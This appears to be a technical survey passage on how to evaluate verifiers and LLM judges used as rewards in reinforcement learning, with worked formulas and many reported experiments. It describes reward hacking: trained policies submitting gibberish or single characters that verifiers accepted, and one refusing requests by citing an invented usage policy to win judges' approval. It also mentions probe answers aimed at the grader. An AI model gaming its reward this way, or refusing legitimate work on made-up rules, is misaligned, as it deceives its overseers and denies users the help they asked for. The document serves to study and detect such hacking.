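Labelling only the cases where two graders disagree takes less work. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) did this for *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, which deals with answers such as matrices and piecewise functions. Human labellers checked 168 cases where math-verify and the OpenAI model o3 gave different verdicts. They found that o3 was right in 94.05% of them, and the researchers chose it as their judge for evaluation. This is good evidence that o3 is more accurate than math-verify on such answers. It isn't enough to estimate o3's overall error rate, because nobody labelled the cases where the graders agreed, and both could be wrong in some of those.

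### Why a panel adds less than its size suggests

If nine judges made independent mistakes, a majority vote would remove most of them. Kohli (2026) tested this in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* with nine language models from seven developers. In the main test, the judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority label of 100 people counted as the correct answer.

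For every pair of judges, Kohli computed the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if both judges fail on exactly the same items. The average φ was 0.391. A standard formula from survey sampling then converts k correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

Adding more judges of this kind can never raise the number above 1/φ, or about 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of the items, and its best member was right on 71.8%. A simulation predicted about 94% for a panel of independent judges with the same individual error rates. On two related datasets, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points.

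Using judges from different developers did not eliminate the correlation, since the three most correlated pairs each combined judges from two different companies. Having the judges reason step by step raised the correlation slightly, and weighting their votes by accuracy barely helped. Unanimity was also weaker evidence than it seems. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong on 9.1% of items, compared with about 0.02% expected if the judges were independent.

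Some of this correlation may come from debatable items, where the majority label is not clearly correct. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of the people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes, far below nine. Kohli did not test judges on grading maths answers against a key, where they have less to disagree about. An evaluator can still use the formula to check a panel on a few hundred labelled answers. The most useful correlation to measure is between the panel and the training judge, because a policy trained against that judge will concentrate on its mistakes, and the panel will miss any that it shares with the judge.

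### A policy that fooled the gold judge

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Their gold judge, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, scored answers to general requests on a scale from 0 to 9. They trained smaller Qwen3 models as judges to reproduce these scores. Some gave a score directly, while others were also trained to imitate the gold judge's reasoning and wrote out their own before scoring. Each small judge then supplied the reward for training a policy, and the gold judge graded that policy on 1,000 held-out prompts.

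With the direct-scoring judges, the training reward rose while the gold score began to fall, the same pattern Gao and colleagues found. Both scores rose with the reasoning judges, so by these scores the reasoning judges had prevented reward hacking.

The outputs were evidence against that reading. The trained model refused the user's request, claiming that it broke a usage policy the model had invented to fit the request, and then declared the refusal appropriate. The same strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, which judges the public benchmark Arena-Hard-V2. On the benchmark's creative-writing part, a model trained from Llama-3.1-8B won about 90% of its comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash and ranked above much stronger models.

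The two checks were less independent than they looked. The training judges had copied the gold judge's reasoning, which Liu and colleagues found was essential to the high gold scores, and GPT-4.1 comes from the same developer as gpt-oss-120b. Testing on new prompts didn't help either, because the policy could use the same strategy on any request. The experimenters had even added a rule against such outputs to the gold judge's instructions after seeing some in a preliminary experiment. Checking outputs against an answer key would have exposed the strategy, since a refusal contains no final answer, but these tasks had no key, so somebody had to read the outputs.

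### A testbed with planted biases

Real judges have many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell how much of a reward comes from each. CHERRL, a testbed that Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) describe in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, plants one known bias in the reward:

training reward = clean score + α × b

One judge applies the rubric to give the clean score. A second judge sets b to 1 if the answer shows a chosen feature and to 0 otherwise. The four possible features are certain words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a particular format. The training reward is the clean score plus α times b, so the gap between their averages is α times the share of answers with the feature. The experimenters set α to 0.5, so a gap of 0.25 means that half the answers have the feature.

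Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on an instruction-following dataset and a healthcare dataset, with one bias per run. In six of the eight settings, the training reward kept rising after the clean score had levelled off or begun to fall. They defined the start of hacking as the first step at which both the gap and the share of high-scoring answers with the feature exceeded set thresholds. Hacking started between step 68 and step 478, depending on the setting. In the slowest setting, a 100-step test would have ended before hacking started, so a mitigation would have appeared to work perfectly even if it had no effect.

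The delay before hacking began followed a pattern similar to the one Egashira and colleagues found for trigger phrases. On the instruction-following data, the favoured words were slightly more common in successful answers during the first 60 steps, and hacking with them began at step 116. Self-praise was more common in unsuccessful answers, and hacking with it began only at step 478.

An outside benchmark could fail to show the damage. The model trained with the self-praise bias scored 23.7 on an instruction-following test, against 33.3 for the model trained on the clean score alone. But it scored higher on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares pairs of answers, with 10.5 against 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the judge model is biased toward the hacked style. CHERRL measures exactly how much reward the planted bias adds, but its clean score also comes from a language model,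 so it is only a proxy for true quality.

### A two-part human audit

A modest number of human labels can give an estimate of accuracy that does not rely on any judge being right. The evaluator samples the outputs that the verifier accepted separately from those that it rejected. In this invented example, the verifier accepts 70% of a policy's outputs. Annotators label 200 accepted outputs, chosen at random, and find 129 correct (64.5%). Of 200 rejected outputs, 33 are correct (16.5%). Weighting each part by its share of all outputs gives

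accuracy = 0.70 × 0.645 + 0.30 × 0.165 = 0.501

standard error = √(0.70² × 0.645 × 0.355 / 200 + 0.30² × 0.165 × 0.835 / 200) = 0.025

Accuracy is therefore about 50%, with a 95% interval from 45% to 55%, although the training reward is 0.70. We can also use the same labels to estimate the verifier's error rates on this policy. Correct outputs make up 50.1% of the total, and outputs that are both correct and accepted make up 45.15%, so the share of correct outputs the verifier accepts, t, is about 0.90. The share of wrong outputs it accepts, f, is about 0.50. These rates match the earlier hypothetical case in which the verifier came to accept more wrong answers.

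The equal split is convenient for finding both kinds of error, but it estimates accuracy no more precisely than 400 outputs drawn at random. Labelling 300 accepted and 100 rejected outputs would reduce the standard error to 2.2 points, because the accepted part is larger and its labels vary more. Comparing two arms requires an audit of each. If each arm's estimate has a standard error of 2.5 points, the difference between them has a standard error of 3.5 points, and a real gain of 3 points could not be distinguished from sampling error.

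### Correcting for the grader's errors

Because labelling is expensive, evaluators often let a judge grade thousands of outputs and use a few human labels to correct the result. The relation R = f + Jq holds for any grader with yes-or-no verdicts if R is the share that it accepts and t and f are its own error rates. Solving for accuracy gives

q = (R − f) / (t − f)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in the *American Journal of Epidemiology* in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) apply it to language-model judges.

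Suppose a judge with t = 0.95 and f = 0.08 accepts 55% of the untreated policy's answers and 58% of the treated policy's (all invented figures). The corrected accuracies are

untreated: (0.55 − 0.08) / 0.87 = 54.0%

treated: (0.58 − 0.08) / 0.87 = 57.5%

The correction increases the uncertainty, because t and f are themselves estimates. In this notation, Lee and colleagues' standard error is

√[R(1 − R)/n + (1 − q)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + q² t(1 − t)/m₁] / (t − f)

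where n is the number of outputs that the judge graded, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of incorrect and correct answers with human labels. With 1,000 graded outputs and 100 labels of each kind, the standard error for the untreated policy is 2.7 points, against 1.6 for the uncorrected score. Grading a million outputs would still leave it at 2.0. Lee and colleagues suggest a pilot of about ten labels of each kind to find out which error rate contributes more uncertainty, and then spending more of the remaining labels on that one.

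If t and f are the same in both arms, the correction cannot change which policy is ahead, because the raw difference is J times the true one. But the untreated policy may have learnt to write answers that fool judges. If its f is 0.14, its corrected accuracy is (0.55 − 0.14) / 0.81 = 50.6%, and the gain from the mitigation is nearly 7 points instead of 3.5. If instead the treated policy has an f of 0.14, its accuracy is 54.3% and the gain almost disappears. A hundred labelled wrong answers are too few to show which case applies, because the interval they give for f, 0.04 to 0.15, includes both values.

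*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that applying the same judge error rates to different models can make a comparison badly misleading. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, an exam-style benchmark, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge, Mistral Large, distinguished correct from incorrect answers much better for Qwen (J = 0.38) than for Gemma (J = 0.09). Gemma scored 12.7 points lower than Qwen on the judge's raw verdicts. Correcting both models with one shared set of error rates widened this gap to 33.0 points, with a 95% interval entirely in Qwen's favor.

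Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence, but the interval ran from −64 to +53 points because dividing by a J close to zero magnifies small errors in the estimates. Fiedler had more success with PPI++, which starts from the share of correct answers in a model's own human-labelled sample. It then adjusts that share by the difference between the judge's average on all outputs and its average on the labelled ones. The adjustment shrinks as the judge gets worse, so with a useless judge the estimate uses only the human labels. In biology, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, three times the true gap.

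The evaluator therefore has to estimate the grader's errors in each arm from that arm's own outputs. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between the two values, with intervals. An interval for the difference that includes zero is not enough to justify pooling the labels. In the maths comparison, that interval included zero, but the shared correction still put Qwen 8.9 points ahead of Gemma when they were within 0.3 points of each other.

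## Testing the verifier with the policy held fixed

Comparing two verifiers on a fixed set of answers requires no training run. Because the answers are fixed, q in R = f + Jq is the same for both verifiers, so any difference in their average scores must come from t and f.

### One set of answers, two verifiers

The evaluator labels each answer as correct or wrong with a validated reference grader, runs both verifiers on the whole set, and computes t and f for each. Overall accuracy is a poor substitute because it depends on the mix of correct and wrong answers, as with VerifyBench's hard cases. In an invented example, verifier A accepts 80% of correct answers and no wrong ones, while verifier B accepts all correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. If half the answers in the set are correct, both verifiers are 90% accurate. If only a tenth are correct, A is 98% accurate and B is 82% accurate.

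Many papers report *recall*, which is the same as t, and *precision*, the share of accepted answers that are correct. Precision also depends on the mix: B's is 83% on the first set and 36% on the second. Anyone who knows the share of correct answers q can recover f from the precision P:

f = tq(1 − P) / [P(1 − q)]

Using the same answers for both verifiers also makes the comparison more precise. Suppose the old verifier accepts 80 of 1,000 wrong answers and the new one accepts 50, because it fixes 40 of the old errors and makes 10 new ones (again invented). The fall in f is 3.0 points, with a standard error of 0.7, compared with 1.1 if each verifier were tested on a separate set of 1,000 wrong answers. The 10 new errors are worth reading one by one, because a policy trained with the new verifier will earn reward for anything that resembles them.

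### A better classifier that made a worse reward

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues tested verifiers both on fixed answers and during training. They took 1,000 problems from each of four maths training sets, collected two answers per problem, and had GPT-4o label all 8,000 examples against the answer key. In a check on 1,000 examples, GPT-4o's labels agreed with human labels at a Cohen's kappa of 0.93.

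The rates given earlier for rule-based maths checkers, at least 99% precision and 86% to 93% recall, come from running three popular checkers on a strong reasoning model's answers. The simplest, which mainly compares strings, had the lowest recall and accepted only 78% of correct answers on the hardest dataset. The other two parse the mathematics and did better.

To recover the correct answers that the rules reject, the experimenters placed a language model behind one of the parsing checkers. The rule grades every answer first, and the model sees only the ones that the rule rejects. The combined rates are

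t = t_rule + (1 − t_rule) × t_model

f = f_rule + (1 − f_rule) × f_model

The model can raise t only by accepting the few correct answers that the rule missed. But it also checks nearly every wrong answer, so almost all of its false positive rate is added to the rule's.

The experimenters tested a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek before and after fine-tuning it on about 20,000 of its own judgements that agreed with GPT-4o. On the answers that the rule had rejected, fine-tuning raised the model's recall from 0.49 to 0.62 and its precision from 0.68 to 0.73. Random guessing had a precision of 0.17 on these answers, so roughly one in six was correct, and the formula above gives an f of about 0.05 both before and after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model was clearly better by this test, but the gain for the whole system was small. On answers to problems from DeepScaleR, one of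 the four datasets, the combined recall rose from 0.968 to 0.973.

Next, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on DeepScaleR with GRPO. At each checkpoint, GPT-4o graded the policy's answers to 1,000 training problems, giving an *oracle* reward to compare with the training reward. The two rewards stayed close when the verifier was the rule alone or the rule with the original model. With the fine-tuned model, the training reward diverged sharply from the oracle reward at about step 450. The oracle reward later fell steeply, and accuracy on the benchmarks collapsed. The policy had learnt to submit a single character or a long stretch of meaningless text, which the verifier accepted as correct.

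The verifier was fine-tuned on labels from GPT-4o, the same model whose judgments later revealed the verifier's errors. But the answers in the fine-tuning data were genuine attempts at the problems by a capable 32-billion-parameter model, so they presumably included few like those the policy ended up writing.

Huang and colleagues repeated the comparison on a second maths dataset and on general science questions. In those tests, the alternative model behind the rule was general-verifier, which other researchers had fine-tuned for grading.

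| Training data | Test | Starting model | Rule alone | Rule + alternative model | Rule + their fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | Average of six maths benchmarks | 41.0 | 55.0 | 57.3 (the model before fine-tuning) | 55.6 |
| Skywork-OR1 | The same six benchmarks | 41.0 | 58.7 | 60.6 (general-verifier) | 55.5 |
| WebInstruct-Verified | GPQA-Diamond, science questions | 36.4 | 41.4 | 45.0 (general-verifier) | 35.9 |

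The maths scores come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they leave out the collapse, and 55.6 overstates the fine-tuned verifier's performance. Each figure also comes from a single run, which makes the small gap between 55.0 and 55.6 hard to interpret. The pattern across the three datasets is more convincing. Adding a model behind the rule raised scores by 1.9 to 3.6 points when the policy did not hack the model, and the fine-tuned model did worse than the unhacked one on all three datasets. On the science questions, the policy trained with the fine-tuned model ended up no better than the starting model.

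### Probing for answers that no verifier should accept

The static test missed the flaw because its wrong answers were genuine attempts at the problems. Huang and colleagues therefore built a second set from 471 DeepScaleR problems and 13 kinds of worthless answer, including stray symbols, meaningless text, confident preambles, explanations with no solution, and instructions aimed at the grader. The share of these answers that a verifier accepts is its false-positive rate on input designed to fool it.

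| Verifier | Confident preambles | Stray symbols | Meaningless text | Reward in training on DeepScaleR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 1.5B model before fine-tuning | 21.7% | 23.6% | 20.8% | Stayed close to the oracle |
| The same model after fine-tuning | 35.0% | 29.5% | 10.6% | Left the oracle near step 450 |
| xVerify-3B-Ia | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% | Stayed within 0.004 of the oracle |

The first two verifiers are generative, whereas xVerify-3B-Ia is discriminative and writes no reasoning. Huang and colleagues suggest that written reasoning makes a verifier easier to attack, because a misleading answer can steer the reasoning and therefore the verdict. They also suspect that training on a plain right-or-wrong decision teaches a verifier to ignore irrelevant style. Every generative verifier they probed accepted some of the worthless answers, and the worst accepted 77.9% of one kind. Larger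 models usually did better, but a 72-billion-parameter maths model still accepted 12.0% on average, compared with 1.2% for a general model of the same size.

They then trained a policy with xVerify-3B-Ia applied after the rule. The training reward never differed from the oracle by more than 0.004, and the gap did not grow. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose to 21.7% by the last steps, compared with 20.4% for the best checkpoint trained with the original DeepSeek model. AIME 2024 has only 30 competition problems, so the 1.3-point difference is weak evidence of a better policy. The more important result is that accuracy did not collapse late in training.

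The probes were less successful at predicting which generative verifier a policy would hack. The DeepSeek model accepted meaningless text twice as often before fine-tuning as after, yet the policy exploited only the fine-tuned version. general-verifier accepted 18.1% of the meaningless texts, and policies trained with it still did better than those trained with the rule. Huang and colleagues argue that their policies were too weak to find the original model's flaws. That seems unlikely, because a policy with the same starting point found the same kinds of flaw in the fine-tuned version. The difference may be partly due to chance, or to the prompt, which included the question only for the fine-tuned verifier.

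A high acceptance rate is therefore a good reason to distrust a verifier, though it doesn't guarantee that training will go wrong. A low rate is reassuring only about the kinds of answer in the probe. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026), which applies automated bug-hunting to verifiers, cautions about its own results that a false-positive rate of zero on the generated cases does not mean a rate of zero on all possible outputs. If a verifier accepts none of 471 meaningless texts, the 95% upper limit on its error rate is about 0.6% for similar texts, but that limit doesn't apply to tricks the test's designers did not think of.

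### A large gain on fixed answers and a small one in training

xVerify also supplies an example of a static test that exaggerated the benefit of a new verifier. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *xVerify*, fine-tuned language models of several sizes on 36,941 labelled answers and tested them on 5,194 others, all of which people had checked. A 3-billion-parameter version was 97.3% accurate, against 65.9% for the rule-based library Math-Verify.

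Much of this 31-point gap comes from questions that Math-Verify isn't designed for. It accepted none of the correct answers to classification questions, where the answer is a label such as a sentiment. On maths questions alone, the gap is 9.5 points (96.2% against 86.7%).

Chen and colleagues then used xVerify as a reward and report an improvement of 18.4% for Qwen2.5-7B over its performance without training. According to Gupta and Joshi, this was only 0.8 points better than training with Math-Verify, probably because the policy adapted to the rule. The survey notes that policies trained with Math-Verify learnt to put their final answer in the LaTeX box that the library looks for. Many of the false negatives in the static test came from models that had not been trained to do this. Since the policy could remove such errors during training, using a verifier that avoided them made little difference.

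Static gains therefore don't translate into training gains at a fixed rate. In Huang and colleagues' first comparison, adding the original DeepSeek model raised recall by only about 3 points on the DeepScaleR answers, but the trained policy gained 2.3. The two experiments used different training set-ups, so the exact ratio doesn't mean much. But the kind of error matters, because a policy can learn to write its answer in a box but may not know which of several equivalent formulas the answer key contains.

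A static test can rule out a poor verifier, but it is much less useful for choosing between two good ones. Gupta and Joshi report that, in Yan and colleagues' work, judges with an accuracy of 81% or less left a policy worse than it started, while judges at 92% or more improved it.

### Answers from the start and the end of training

The policy's outputs shift as it trains, so the evaluator should repeat the static test on answers from the end of training. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting both error rates, or J with an interval, on the policy's own outputs at both points. They cite a verifier without reference answers whose true-negative rate fell from 0.68 to 0.17 as the model writing the answers became stronger, so its false-positive rate f rose from 0.32 to 0.83. That experiment involved no reinforcement learning. In the survey, the same decline is only a hypothesis for verifiers that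 do see a reference answer.

The end of training is a different place for each verifier. These invented false-positive rates show why both verifiers should grade the final answers from both runs:

| Source of the answers | f of the old verifier | f of the new verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| End of the run with the old verifier | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| End of the run with the new verifier | 0.09 | 0.35 |

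The policy trained with the new verifier has found other tricks, which appear only in the last row. In the first two rows, the new verifier looks like a clear success and rejects most of the tricks that fooled its predecessor. An evaluator can fill in those two rows before using the new verifier in training, but the last row requires a training run. By then, the evaluator can use the static test to explain the result but no longer to predict it.

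If the training log includes an oracle reward, the gap between the training reward and the oracle reward gives a lower limit on f without further labelling. In Huang and colleagues' run on science questions, the training reward rose to about 0.2 above the oracle reward. If the oracle was right, at least 20% of the policy's outputs were wrong answers that the verifier accepted, so f was above 0.2.

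*No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robot policies, finds that researchers seldom report both a verifier's agreement with people and how much the policy trained with it improves.

Static audits are more predictive when the verifier's errors are tied to particular problems, as in Zhang's experiment with incomplete unit tests. Gupta and Joshi note that repairing the 18 worst test suites in that experiment removes about half of the false positives. Exploitable errors are harder to anticipate, because the starting model may produce the output that triggers them too rarely for an audit to catch.

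### Best-of-n as a test of the verifier

Best-of-n sampling, which Gao and colleagues used to optimise against reward models, can also test a verifier with the policy held fixed. For each problem, the verifier picks one of n candidate answers, and the reference grader marks it. If two verifiers choose from the same candidates, any difference in accuracy comes from the verifiers.

The result lies on a scale with two natural reference points. Picking at random gives pass@1, the chance that a single answer is correct. A perfect verifier would find a correct answer whenever there is one, which gives pass@n, the chance that at least one of the n answers is correct. A verifier's share of the possible gain is

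(accuracy of the picks − pass@1) / (pass@n − pass@1)

In a hypothetical example, pass@1 is 40% and pass@8 is 70%. The old verifier's picks are 52% correct and the new one's are 58%, so the old verifier recovers 40% of the 30-point gap and the new one recovers 60%. A verifier whose picks are less than 40% correct does worse than picking a sample at random, and its share of the gap is negative. This scale is misleading on multiple-choice questions, because eight random guesses among four options include the right one 90% of the time. No verifier could recover that gain from final answers alone without knowing the answer key.

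Best-of-n selection and training depend on different properties of a verifier. If a verifier only accepts or rejects, and the evaluator picks at random among the accepted answers, selection multiplies the odds of a correct answer by t/f. The speed of learning under random errors depends on J instead. Suppose the policy solves a problem 40% of the time, and two verifiers each have a J of 0.3. With n = 8, the evaluator picks a correct answer about 75% of the time using the verifier with t = 0.3 and f = 0, including the cases where that verifier rejects all eight answers and the evaluator has to pick one at random. With the other verifier, which has t = 1 and f = 0.7, the figure is only 49%.

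The choice of n also matters, because a small n can miss rare tricks that training could reinforce. Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains a trick that earns the verifier's highest score. With n = 8, the trick appears among the candidates for 0.8% of problems and hardly affects the result. With n = 1,000, it appears for 63% of them. In Huang and colleagues' training runs, the policy wrote eight answers to each of 1,024 problems per step, so a trick this rare would appear about eight times in each step, and the update could reinforce it each time. Best-of-8 is a very mild form of optimisation, with a KL divergence of only about 1.2 from the original policy.

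Running the test at several values of n, up to the largest that the available compute allows, gives some warning of verifier errors. If accuracy levels off or falls as n grows while pass@n keeps rising, the verifier is giving its highest scores to wrong answers. But the curve at small n may not predict accuracy at larger n. Gupta and Joshi cite a theoretical result that the accuracy reachable with an imperfect verifier depends on how many correct answers it still accepts when its threshold is strict enough to reject almost all wrong ones. Tests that use little compute cannot measure this.

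### Causal Reward Adjustment

In *Causal Reward Adjustment*, Song, Song and colleagues (2025) tested a mitigation with the policy frozen. Their verifier was a *process reward model*, which scores each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. Such models sometimes give high scores to wrong steps. In one example, a step required x to be both at least 5 and at most −5, and the reward model scored it at 0.973. Song and colleagues attribute these errors to stylistic features, such as step length or a stock phrase, that correlated with high scores in the reward model's training data.

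Their correction has three stages. They train sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's internal activity down into many separate features, on the reward model's activity over more than 190,000 reasoning steps. They then label steps as hacks if they are wrong but score highly, and look for features whose average activity differs strongly between hacks and other steps. Finally, they rescore each step with the suspect feature set to a range of values z and average the results:

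adjusted score = Σ (score with the feature set to z) × (frequency of z in the data)

A step thus gets the same credit for the suspect feature whether or not the feature is present. When Song and colleagues applied this method, the scores of hacked steps fell by about 0.04 on average, while the scores of normal steps barely changed. Changing randomly chosen features had almost no effect on the scores of either group.

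Three language models attempted the maths problems in MATH and the easier GSM8K, guided by adjusted scores from one of two reward models. Average accuracy rose from 57.3% to 60.2% on MATH and from 77.9% to 79.5% on GSM8K. All twelve combinations of language model, reward model and problem set improved, by 2.0 to 3.6 points on MATH and by 0.3 to 2.9 on GSM8K. The smallest gain came from a model that already solved 96.8% of the GSM8K problems. Since the language models' weights didn't change, the adjusted scores must have caused the improvement, apart from sampling noise.

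The experiment used beam search with four beams rather than plain best-of-n. The reward model scores partial solutions after every step, and the policy continues only the highest-scoring ones, so changing the scores affects which solutions the policy finishes as well as which one the system picks. The main results do not include pass@n for the finished solutions, so it is unclear how much of the possible gain the adjustment recovered.

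A policy trained against the adjusted score might not keep this improvement. Song and colleagues identified the suspect features from hacks by policies that had never trained against this reward model. The adjusted score still rewards any other features that the reward model overvalues. A frozen policy produces those features as often as before, but a policy in training would earn more reward by producing them more often. It could also learn to write wrong steps that score well without the suspect features. Testing for either effect requires two training runs, one with the original scores and one with the adjusted scores, and a grader that neither run has used.

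## Comparing trained policies with the grader held fixed

After both training runs, the evaluator has three policies: the starting model, the policy trained without the mitigation and the policy trained with it. Each training log contains scores only from the verifier used in that run, so to compare the policies, the evaluator has all three answer the same test problems, saves the answers, and grades each one with the old reward, the new reward and the reference grader. The prompt, tools and file permissions at test time also have to be the same for all three.

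### Every policy under every grader

Suppose a mitigation only reduces false negatives. The old verifier accepts 80% of correct answers and the new one accepts 95%, while both accept 5% of wrong answers (all figures are invented). The starting model solves half of the problems. Since R = f + Jq, its reward is 0.05 + 0.75 × 0.50 = 0.425 under the old verifier and 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.50 = 0.50 under the new one. Changing the verifier raises the reward by 0.075 without changing the policy.

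Now suppose that training with the old verifier brings accuracy to 60% and also teaches the policy to write its answers in a form this verifier recognises, so that t rises to 0.95. Training with the new verifier brings accuracy to 62%. The new verifier doesn't require that form, so this policy doesn't learn it, and the old verifier still accepts only 80% of its correct answers.

| Policy | Old reward | New reward | Reference grader |
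|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.425 | 0.500 | 0.50 |
| Untreated | 0.590 | 0.590 | 0.60 |
| Treated | 0.515 | 0.608 | 0.62 |

The answers within a row are the same, so any differences come from the graders, while each column applies one grader to different policies. The two training logs contain only four of the nine cells. In the reference column, accuracy rose by 10 points without the mitigation and by 12 with it. The logged rewards alone would suggest that the mitigation reduced the improvement, since they rose by 16.5 points in the untreated run (from 0.425 to 0.590) and by 10.8 in the treated run (from 0.500 to 0.608).

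Which policy scores higher also depends on the column. The treated policy scores 7.5 points below the untreated one under the old verifier, but 1.8 points above it under the new verifier. A verifier tends to give higher scores to the policy trained against it, because that policy has learnt what the verifier accepts. In this example it learnt a harmless format, but it could equally have learnt a trick. If a policy scores higher under both training verifiers, that is somewhat better evidence that it is more accurate, but the verifiers may share a flaw. The evaluator therefore needs the reference column to compare accuracy and the other two columns to explain the training logs.

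### Splitting a difference in reward

When one verifier grades two policies, the difference in reward has an exact breakdown into a part from accuracy and parts from the verifier's two error rates. The reward is R = tq + f(1 − q), a sum of two products. The change in any product ab is the mean of a times the change in b, plus the mean of b times the change in a. Applied to both products, with Δ for the treated value minus the untreated one, this gives

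Δ(tq) = (mean t)Δq + (mean q)Δt

Δ[f(1 − q)] = −(mean f)Δq + (1 − mean q)Δf

and adding the two lines gives

ΔR = (mean t − mean f)Δq + (mean q)Δt + (1 − mean q)Δf

Suppose an untreated run ends with many false positives and a mitigation removes most of them (again with invented numbers):

| | Untreated | Treated | Mean | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy q | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.53 | +0.06 |
| True-positive rate t | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
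| False-positive rate f | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.31 | −0.38 |
| Reward R | 0.700 | 0.557 | | −0.143 |

The accuracy part is (0.90 − 0.31) × 0.06, or +3.5 points. The part from t is zero, and the part from f is 0.47 × (−0.38), or −17.9 points. Apart from rounding, these add up to the 14.3-point fall in reward. The treated policy solves 6 percentage points more of the problems, but this raises the reward by only 3.5 points because the verifier separates correct from wrong answers imperfectly. The loss of unearned reward is about five times as large, so the reward falls even though accuracy rises.

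This can't be determined from the reward alone, because a treated policy with an accuracy of 0.44 and an f of 0.288 would also score 0.557. The split would then be −3.0 points from accuracy and −11.2 from false positives, so the mitigation would have removed many false positives but made the policy less accurate.

Using the means of t and f is a convention. The accuracy part would be 2.4 points with the untreated run's values and 4.7 with the treated run's. The means give the value halfway between and leave no remainder, which is why demographers have long split differences between populations this way. The split does not show what caused each part. If a policy gets more problems right because it has stopped using a trick, the accuracy part and the false-positive part have the same cause.

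The formula requires each policy's own t and f, measured in the two-part human audit. If the mitigation changed the verifier, the evaluator first subtracts the effect of the new scoring on the untreated policy's answers, then splits the rest with the formula. In the old-reward column of the nine-cell table, the formula attributes +1.65 points to accuracy and −9.15 to the fall in t, so the treated policy's lower reward is due entirely to format.

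### Two training verifiers and one panel

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, by Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI, applies this design most fully. Their questions in medicine and science have no short final answer, so each comes with a rubric. A judge marks each criterion as met or not met, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. "Accuracy" in this experiment is therefore the weighted share of criteria that the reference judges mark as met.

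The experimenters trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO four times, once with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong judge (GPT-OSS-120B) in each of two subjects. Within a subject, the prompts, rubrics and training settings were the same. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 supplied the reference reward, using the same rubrics and grading instructions. The training and reference rewards differ only in the judge, so a gap between them on the same answers comes from the judges' verdicts.

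On the starting model's answers, before any training, GPT-4o-mini (the weak judge) agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B (the strong judge) agreed on 92.1% in both subjects. The weak judge wrongly credited criteria more often than it wrongly rejected them. In science, it wrongly credited 19.8% of all criteria and wrongly rejected 4.4%, so it credited 15.4 percentage points more of them than the panel did. The strong judge credited 3.1 points more than the panel.

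During training with the weak judge, the training reward rose steeply while the panel's reward rose much less. In medicine, the panel's reward rose from 0.246 at the start to about 0.379 at step 250, then fell to 0.360 by step 450. The policy improved on the starting model by the panel's standard, but the training reward kept rising long after that improvement had stopped. With the strong judge, the two rewards stayed close.

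To measure what training was adding at each stage, Mahmoud and colleagues compared checkpoints 25 steps apart on 300 test prompts. They define

exploitation rate = Σ wNU / Σ wN

where the sums run over all criteria, w is a criterion's weight, N is 1 if the training judge credits the criterion now but did not credit it at the previous checkpoint, and U is 1 if all three panel members reject it. If the judge newly credits 200 equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects 90 of them, for example, the rate is 45%.

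Under the weak judge, the rate rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. When the experimenters repeated the medical run with larger policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rate again began near 39% and rose by about 25 points, although these policies earned more reward from the panel.

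The 65% is a share of new credits, so it does not mean that 65% of the final reward was unearned. The rate can also rise without new exploitation. If real improvement stops while the judge keeps making random mistakes, some criteria will still switch from uncredited to credited at each checkpoint, and a larger share of those switches will be mistakes. Ruling this out requires the panel's reward, which in the medical run was flat or falling while the training reward rose. Random switching in both directions would not produce that pattern.

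GPT-5.4 also wrote a one-sentence diagnosis of each of the 53,447 wrong credits, and a smaller model sorted the diagnoses. In 36.0% of cases, the judge had accepted an answer that met only part of a compound criterion. In 34.6%, it had treated something unstated in the answer as stated, and in 29.4% it had accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. The weak judge made about seven times as many wrong credits as the strong one, but the proportions of each type of error were nearly the same.

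### Checks outside the panel

Mahmoud and colleagues also tested the medical policies on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark with rubrics written by physicians. GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training or the panel, graded the responses. The score of the policy trained with the weak judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. With the strong judge, the score rose to 0.319 at step 350 and ended at 0.316. The paper reports that the late decline erased 25% of the weak-judge run's gain, but its scores imply 19%. Either way, the decline is consistent with the one in the panel's scores, and it appeared on rubrics the policy had never trained on.

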